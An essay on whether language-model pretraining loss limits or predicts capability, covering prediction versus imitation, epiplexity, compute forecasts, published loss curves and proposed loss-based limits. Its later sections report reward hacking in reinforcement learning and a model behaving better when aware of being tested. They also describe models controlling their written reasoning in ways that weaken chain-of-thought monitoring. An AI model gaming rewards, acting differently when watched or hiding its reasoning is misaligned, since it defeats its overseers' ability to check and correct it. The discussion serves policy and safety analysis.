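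In a reply, Jan Kulveit accepts that models need not stop at human level but thinks this comparison makes no sense. Human brains also constantly predict what the senses will report, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything observable in the universe. Neither task has an upper limit, so what matters is how each system uses its limited resources. Trying to predict lottery numbers, for example, reveals little about a person's intelligence. A model with limited resources may also end up imitating people, because the most efficient way to predict someone's systematic errors may be to reproduce the reasoning that leads to them.

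AI researcher Paul Christiano compares prediction to a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's next move, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which in one sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult. Similarly, we can infer little about a model whose loss is well above the minimum from the difficulty of perfect prediction.

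Christiano also distinguishes two ways a model could be useful. It could work out how a news story will end in order to predict the text, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the ending. If the second method gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He expects models to be far smarter than people in the limit, but thinks AI will transform the world well before that limit, so which method works better remains an empirical question.

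In later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky endorsed a modest reading of his claim, that the task of predicting text is harder than predicting it as well as a human does. The same is true of almost any task, including chess and computing digits of π. This modest claim is enough to refute the original inference, because it means training continues to reward better predictions after a model passes human level. It doesn't show how far a real model will get, or whether the model will reason differently from people. One reviewer added that the debate had become academic by 2024, since developers were also training models on synthetic data and with reinforcement learning.

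A commenter called titotal doubted that prediction could lead far beyond human play in chess, arguing that a model trained only on human games would learn to play like humans and lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games state the winner first, a user can begin with "White wins" and let the model supply the moves. Suppose that in some position 90% of White players choose a move that wins half the time and 10% choose one that wins 90% of the time. The better move occurs in 17% of the games that White won, so a model that perfectly imitates these games would, after "White wins", play it 17% of the time instead of 10%. This raises White's chance of winning from 54% to 57%. Such gains could add up over many moves, but they come only from moves that people already play.

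### Two secret primes

Suppose a writer picks two 300-digit primes at random and prints their product, then the smaller prime, then the larger. Finding the primes is easy, because about one in 690 numbers of that size is prime and fast tests can identify them. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes from the product.

There are about 1.3 × 10²⁹⁷ primes of 300 digits, so a random choice of one has an entropy of 684 nats. A random pair has 1,368 nats, after subtracting ln 2 because order doesn't matter. Each product has only one pair of prime factors, so the product contains all 1,368 nats, and the factors have no entropy once the product is given.

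The table gives the loss of an ideal predictor with unlimited computation, and of a simple predictor that can multiply, divide and test for primes but can't factor.

| Part of the text | Ideal predictor (nats) | Predictor that can't factor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1,368 | About 1,380 |
| Smaller prime | 0 | About 684 |
| Larger prime | 0 | 0 |
| Whole text | 1,368 | About 2,064 |

The limited predictor has to treat the product as an almost random 600-digit number and the smaller prime as a random prime. It can then calculate the larger prime by dividing the product by the smaller one.

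A better method could reduce the 684 nats, but no fast predictor can bring them close to zero unless factoring is easy. Suppose a fast predictor had an average loss of 10 nats on the smaller prime. By Jensen's inequality, a sample from its predictions would be the right prime with an average probability, over products, of at least e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Anyone could then factor many products by sampling repeatedly and checking each answer.

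Imitating the writer is much easier than predicting the text. A program can pick two primes, store them, and print the product followed by the stored primes. Its texts have exactly the same distribution as the writer's, so not even an ideal judge could tell the two apart. But if someone else supplies the product, the program can't give the probability of the first digit of the smaller prime.

An ordinary language model can't use this method, because it generates each token from probabilities that depend only on the text so far. It has to print a product before it has chosen any primes, and then find primes that fit. If it can't factor, it will print a number that doesn't divide the product, and a judge with a computer will notice. For this kind of model, imitating the writer is as hard as predicting the text. A model that writes hidden notes before its visible answer could choose the primes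 there first and imitate the writer without factoring.

The difficulty also disappears if the writer prints the primes before the product. The limited predictor can then multiply the primes to get the product, so its total loss is 1,368 nats, the same as the ideal predictor's. The order therefore affects the lowest loss that a limited predictor can reach, even though the entropy is the same in both orders.

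The entropy rate is the minimum loss for any predictor, but predictors with a given amount of computation have a higher minimum. Over the 1,200 digits of the text, the entropy is 1.14 nats per digit and the limited predictor's loss is 1.72. If researchers fitted a scaling law to models that all worked like this predictor, the curve would level off near 1.72, and they would mistake 0.58 nats per digit of divergence for entropy.

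### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define quantities for observers with limited computation. They consider programs that can do two things within a time limit: generate a sample, and give the probability of any text. The program with the stored primes doesn't qualify, because it can do only the first. Among the programs that do qualify, they choose the one that minimises

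length of the program + average surprise of the data under the program

with both terms in bits. The surprise under the chosen program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data are for an observer with that much time. The length of the program is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure the observer can learn from the data.

A pseudorandom generator shows why the two need separate names. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the entropy of the output is only 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for fast programs the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, while the epiplexity is close to a small constant, because such programs can learn almost nothing from the output. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as much of modern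 cryptography does.

They also prove a general version of the result about order. For a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, the total time-bounded entropy is higher when the output comes before the input. They observed the same effect with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. They applied a rule that researchers believe is hard to reverse for eight steps. A trained network predicted the final row from the first with a loss equal to the entropy, but its loss stayed above the entropy when it predicted the first row from the final one.

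Other experiments test whether a predictor must learn things that the source never used. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gave the motivating example, a murder mystery. A model that can predict the murderer's name must have worked it out from the clues, whereas the author could choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards. To imitate this, Finzi and colleagues ran the same automaton for four steps from a random row of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells from the network and had it predict the result. With h cells hidden, the network's loss fell to the entropy of h bits, but the computation this required grew exponentially with h. This is what one would expect if the network were trying all 2^h possible starts and eliminating those that didn't fit.

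In a second, easier task, the source generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of transition probabilities, and the network saw only part of the table. It learned to use the visible part and infer the hidden part from the sequence so far, and its loss reached the theoretical minimum for that combination. The generating program has the whole table, so it does not need to infer anything. This is strong evidence for the general form of Yudkowsky's claim, in a case where the right answer is known. The two tasks also support Kulveit's reply, since the network learned to infer the hidden information when this was easy, but needed exponentially more computation when it was hard.

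Networks don't always learn more structure when given more computation. On another automaton, networks with little computation learned increasingly complex shortcuts, apparently by recognising patterns that move and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, a network that simulated the rule one step at a time became the better choice. The measured epiplexity then dropped abruptly, because this simulation takes a much shorter program.

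Finzi and colleagues also tested chess, using records that gave either the moves or the final position first. Networks that had to reconstruct the moves from the final position had a higher loss and higher epiplexity. With further training, they matched the other networks at chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Among natural data, web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small photographs had the least, with over 99% of their information counting as random. These figures are estimates from particular networks. The quick method, which measures the area between a training curve and its final loss, usually gives a result several times larger than the more rigorous one. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a network learned will help with a given task.

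### Could a near-perfect replica exceed human ability?

If human text includes products followed by their prime factors, a model that predicts it perfectly must be able to factor those products, which nobody can do by reading them. The writers' abilities therefore don't limit those of a perfect predictor. But if factoring is infeasible, so is perfect next-token prediction of this text, and even the best model anyone can build will have some KL divergence from it.

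A model can imitate human text almost perfectly without being able to factor large numbers. Suppose one document in a million is a list entry of this kind, and a model always treats the smaller prime as random. This adds 684 nats to the divergence on that document but only 0.0007 nats to the average over all documents. With 1,000 tokens per document, that is less than a millionth of a nat per token, which is far too little to detect in a measured loss, so pretraining gives little reward for learning to factor. More common inferences, such as who is writing or what a described experiment found, affect the loss much more and are often easier to learn, so models are more likely to become superhuman at those.

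A model's superhuman ability to predict text may also not show in what it writes. A perfect replica answers exam questions correctly only as often as people do, even if it could predict exactly which questions each person would get wrong. To draw on a greater ability, a user has to find a context where predicting the human continuation requires it, such as a text that gives the product of two primes before the primes themselves, or an experiment's method before its results. The writers of these texts didn't work out the answer from the preceding text, because one chose the primes in advance and the other ran the experiment. After an unsolved problem, people write conjectures and failed attempts, so a perfect replica would write them too.

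## Does a falling loss show how capable a model is?

A model that writes exactly as people do can do whatever people do in writing, as often as they do it. Forecasters have therefore used the compute needed to imitate human text almost perfectly as an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level ability. That bound was very high, and by 2026 models using far less compute were doing research.

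### Forecasts that relied on imitation

Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that matching human experts' performance takes at most as much compute as copying them, since there may be an easier way. They applied this to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They assumed that a language model would be transformative once it could write long enough texts without an expert reliably recognising them as machine-written. Epoch's staff guessed the length required, and their estimates had a 15th percentile of 3,129 tokens and an 85th percentile of 141,714.

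The middle of that range is about 21,000 tokens, and the middle of their range for the slowdown factor is about 53. For odds of 10 to 1, the divergence can be at most 53 × 2.303 ÷ 21,000, or 0.0058 nats per token. Liu's formula for reducible loss reaches this value at about 1.5 × 10³⁴ operations. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later fitted to the same experiments, it does so at about 7 × 10³¹ operations. The full distribution was far wider, and part of it lay below 10²⁵ operations. Training runs of that size had already taken place without producing transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu shifted the distribution upwards.

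Liu applied the method to science. His essay treats peer review as a Turing test and counts artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having arrived when an AI scientist's papers pass it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Against a judge with a slowdown factor of 10, GPT-4 would last about 170 tokens, or 150 words.
2. A typical paper has 4,000 words, 27 times as many, so the divergence has to be 27 times smaller.
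3. Under the scaling law, that takes about two billion times GPT-4's compute.
4. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the bill is $2 × 10¹⁶, or about 200 years of world output at its 2023 level.

Even if the world spent half its output on the project, and that output grew by 2% a year, paying for it would take 110 years.

The 200-year figure depends heavily on the scaling law. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, GPT-4 can imitate human text for about 226 words, and the paper is 18 times as long. Imitating a text that long would take about ten million times GPT-4's compute, which would cost about one year of world output. Liu never expected anyone to pay for such a model. He concluded that the first AGI would come from something other than scaling up GPT, such as better data or a better architecture.

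### What happened by 2026

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed this in December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the loss figures that Anthropic published the same day. Liu's formula gives a model trained with 10²⁶ operations a divergence of 0.106 nats per token. His judge would need about 220 tokens, roughly the length of an abstract, to distinguish that model's text from human text.

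Models now do much more than write abstracts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The results are uneven, with 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. People remain central to the work. In mathematics, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before one model began solving them one after another.

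These are OpenAI's models and the compute figure is Anthropic's, but the two companies' best released models have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4.

Better methods explain part of the gap between forecast and outcome, because Liu's calculation used the 2022 scaling law. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark results to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would grow about 3,000-fold in four and a half years, so 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 would achieve as much as about 3 × 10²⁹ with 2022 methods. The lower of the two estimates above is still about 200 times that number, and the higher is about 50,000 times it.

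The larger mistake was to require imitation at all. A reviewer checks whether a proof is correct, and it can be correct even if its phrasing shows that a machine wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu called their result an upper bound for this reason, but Liu's estimate lost that qualification when Liu treated peer review as a Turing test.

The bound still holds, because reaching the same ability with less compute doesn't contradict it, but it was too loose to help predict dates. Barnett and Besiroglu had proposed testing how loose it was by applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go and comparing the results with the compute it had actually taken to master those games. Liu's conclusion has also held up, since the systems that do research in 2026 have had a great deal of training beyond next-token prediction.

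### OpenAI's loss curve

Forecasts like these needed a scaling law because no leading company published its losses. OpenAI did so in November 2026, when Pachocki released the figures for its base models on a fixed set of code from the company's own codebase. He regards pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities, and everything afterwards, from prompts to reinforcement learning, as ways of drawing them out. On this view, one number describes most of the progress:

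- GPT-3.5, at about 0.99 nats per token, could hold a fluent conversation.
- GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.
- A model at about 0.76 produced the results in mathematics.

The list records which abilities appeared at each loss, but Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted them from the losses. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

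The loss has also fallen unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from training after pretraining. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI doing the research.

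Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which has a loss of 0.819, is the only model from outside OpenAI that readers can place on this curve, because Microsoft used the same text and tokenizer. Its divergence is therefore about 0.09 nats per token lower than GPT-4's and about 0.06 higher than that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761. Mustafa Suleyman puts MAI-2 Base in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may still favour OpenAI, which has long used this test set to guide its research and may train on code in a similar style.

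### How much of the divergence has gone?

Between GPT-4 and the model that solved the mathematics problems, the loss fell 16%, from 0.91 to 0.76. The fall in the divergence depends on the entropy of OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. The table shows this fall for two invented values of that entropy, in nats per token. The last row is a hypothetical step to the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities.

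| Loss | Fall in loss | Fall in divergence if entropy is 0.50 | Fall in divergence if entropy is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 0.08 | 16% | 24% |
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 0.15 | 37% | 58% |
| 0.76 to 0.69 | 0.07 | 27% | 64% |

If the entropy of human text is 0.50, the next step would remove a smaller share of the divergence than the last one did. If the entropy is 0.65, the next step would remove a larger share, even though the loss would fall by less than half as much as in the last step. An ideal judge would need about 12 tokens to recognise the model with a loss of 0.69 if the entropy is 0.50, and about 58 if it is 0.65.

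The published losses only put an upper limit on the entropy of the test code. An unreleased OpenAI model has a loss of 0.732, so the entropy can't be higher than that, apart from sampling error. Coding agents may also have written part of the test code, in which case the divergence measures the model's distance from a mixture of people and machines rather than from human writers alone.

### Equal losses, different abilities

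Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He published the losses of Anthropic's models along with their scores on the capabilities index. The table gives some of the values that 机器之心 reports from his charts.

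| Model | Loss of base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

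*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves can be compared, not their values, because each company uses its own data and units. The companies' scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

Within each company, though, loss is clearly a poor guide to score. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in score. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. The scores don't depend on Anthropic's way of testing, since Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, gives o1 142.67 and o3 147.06.

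### Why reinforcement learning moves a model away from imitation

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to what people wrote. Reinforcement learning rewards it for what its own text achieves, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. In a common version, training looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × D(π‖q)

where q is the base model and β sets how strongly the second term holds the new model close to it. The best solution multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that grows with its reward:

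π(x) = q(x) × e^(reward/β) / Z

where Z again rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose people solve a certain kind of problem 1% of the time, and the base model replicates them perfectly. Training gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The odds of a correct solution start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by e^(1/β).

| β | Correct solutions | Divergence from human solutions (nats per solution) |
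|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0 |
| 0.218 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 0.109 | 99% | 4.50 |

The loss on human solutions rises by exactly the amount in the last column, because the entropy of the human source does not change. The model in the last row is far more capable than the people it first learned to imitate, but far worse at predicting what they write. Without the second term, nothing would keep the model close to the base model.

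The companies publish the base model's loss, which this training doesn't change, so o1 can have the same loss as GPT-4o and still behave very differently. The trained model's loss on human text would reflect its style more than its skill. A trained model also writes long chains of reasoning unlike anything in its pretraining data, and a small divergence in human contexts doesn't limit what it writes in those chains. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. Loss measures how well the model predicts the next token without reasoning first.

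Pretraining still matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the base model sometimes does. This fits Pachocki's view that later training draws out abilities that pretraining created, but "drawing out" understates a change from 1% to 99% in how often the model does something.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its benchmark index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI warns that the data can't separate the effects of several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning, more compute at the time of use and the reasoning text itself. Progress did not accelerate on one benchmark, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

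The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes, in a late 2026 comment on their *Shortform* thread, that the speed-up of 2024 was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace only in late 2025. If each company sped up once, at a different time, the reason may be that they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at different times. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with the research. The dates don't rule that out, but agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up.

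### How well does loss predict benchmark scores?

Loss can be a poor guide to a test score even without reinforcement learning. Suppose one model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.40 and each of three wrong answers 0.20. A second model gives the right answer 0.45 but one of the wrong answers 0.50. The second model has the lower loss, 0.80 nats against 0.92, but gets the question wrong because its most probable answer is wrong. Loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, whereas accuracy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers. The average loss over a test can therefore fall smoothly while accuracy changes in jumps.

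*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one index, which removes some of this noise and avoids the problem that single benchmarks soon become too easy. 机器之心 gives both the loss and the index score for seven Anthropic models from June 2026 onwards. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the other pair, an internal model from August has a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less.

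Ranking the same models by date works about as well as ranking them by loss. Mowshowitz asks, about Pachocki's mathematics results, how much of the correlation simply reflects everything improving over time. Separating the effect of loss from that of date would require models from the same period whose base models had different losses but received the same later training. Among the published pairs, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come closest, since neither is a reasoning model. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points, which suggests that a better base model helps, though the two are almost a year apart.

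Pachocki predicts that as the loss approaches the entropy, progress will appear to slow, but smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Part of this is arithmetic, because the same fall in loss removes a larger share of the divergence when the divergence is small. A fall of 0.05 nats per token removes nearly half of a divergence of 0.11, but only about an eighth of a divergence of 0.41. Whether a model's ability improves in proportion to the share removed depends on what the remaining errors are.

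A model's remaining errors could be errors of reasoning. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step lets a model complete arguments about ten times as long, but it lowers the loss by only about 0.009 nats on the tokens that decide a step, and by much less averaged over all tokens. The remaining errors could equally be in predicting which of two variable names a programmer prefers. Removing those would lower the divergence just as much without making the model better at mathematics.

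The published figures so far count against the claim. The index rose 3.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but 1.9 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. For Anthropic, in its own units, it rose 10 points per 0.01 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, and 6.6 between Fable 5 and the internal model of November. According to 机器之心, Cotra and Denain also found no speed-up in the index to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

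But this is weak evidence. Later training affects the scores at both ends of each comparison, and a point at the top of the index may not represent the same gain in ability as a point lower down. More importantly, Pachocki's claim is about the stage when the loss starts to level off. OpenAI's loss was falling faster in 2026 than ever before, so its models have probably not reached that stage, and no one has yet been able to test the claim there.

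### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the losses to propose a limit. He wants developers to agree on a first threshold, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can meet a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He argues that benchmarks go out of date, as those for GPT-2 did by the time of GPT-4, while loss remains informative and can warn of abilities that nobody thought to test for. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

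Regulators could set such a limit without knowing the entropy, because the loss on a fixed text is a definite number. But when spacing later limits, they couldn't tell from the losses alone whether they were allowing a small step or a large one. A step from 0.75 to 0.70 would remove a fifth of the divergence if the entropy is 0.50, and half of it if the entropy is 0.65.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse than it is. They normally lower the loss towards the end of pretraining by reducing the size of each training adjustment, and they could change how they do this. They could also train partly on an objective other than next-token prediction, or test the model on text formatted differently from the training text. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks none of this need harm the model once reinforcement learning is complete. The company would lose almost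 nothing, since customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. By contrast, to lower a capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in how one assigns rewards can train a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. IT之家, another Chinese news site, reports Anthropic's scores for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, has the worst score at 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scores 3.10, Opus 5.5 scores 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scores 2.67.

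These scores support Kaplan's argument only indirectly. There are only four models, and he concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which could make its behaviour look better than it is. The models differ in the size of their base, but the worry is about small bases that receive unusually heavy reinforcement learning, and none of the four was trained that way.

Loss may be the better warning sign that overseers will have less of a model's reasoning to read. OpenAI has found that as the loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked to. He expects monitoring programs to improve along with the models they monitor.

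Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure and asked for limits that also use other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also proposes a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

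Both would replace a cruder measure, the number of operations used in training. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their strictest duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold most of Anthropic's 2026 models didn't reach. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for the experiments needed to do so.
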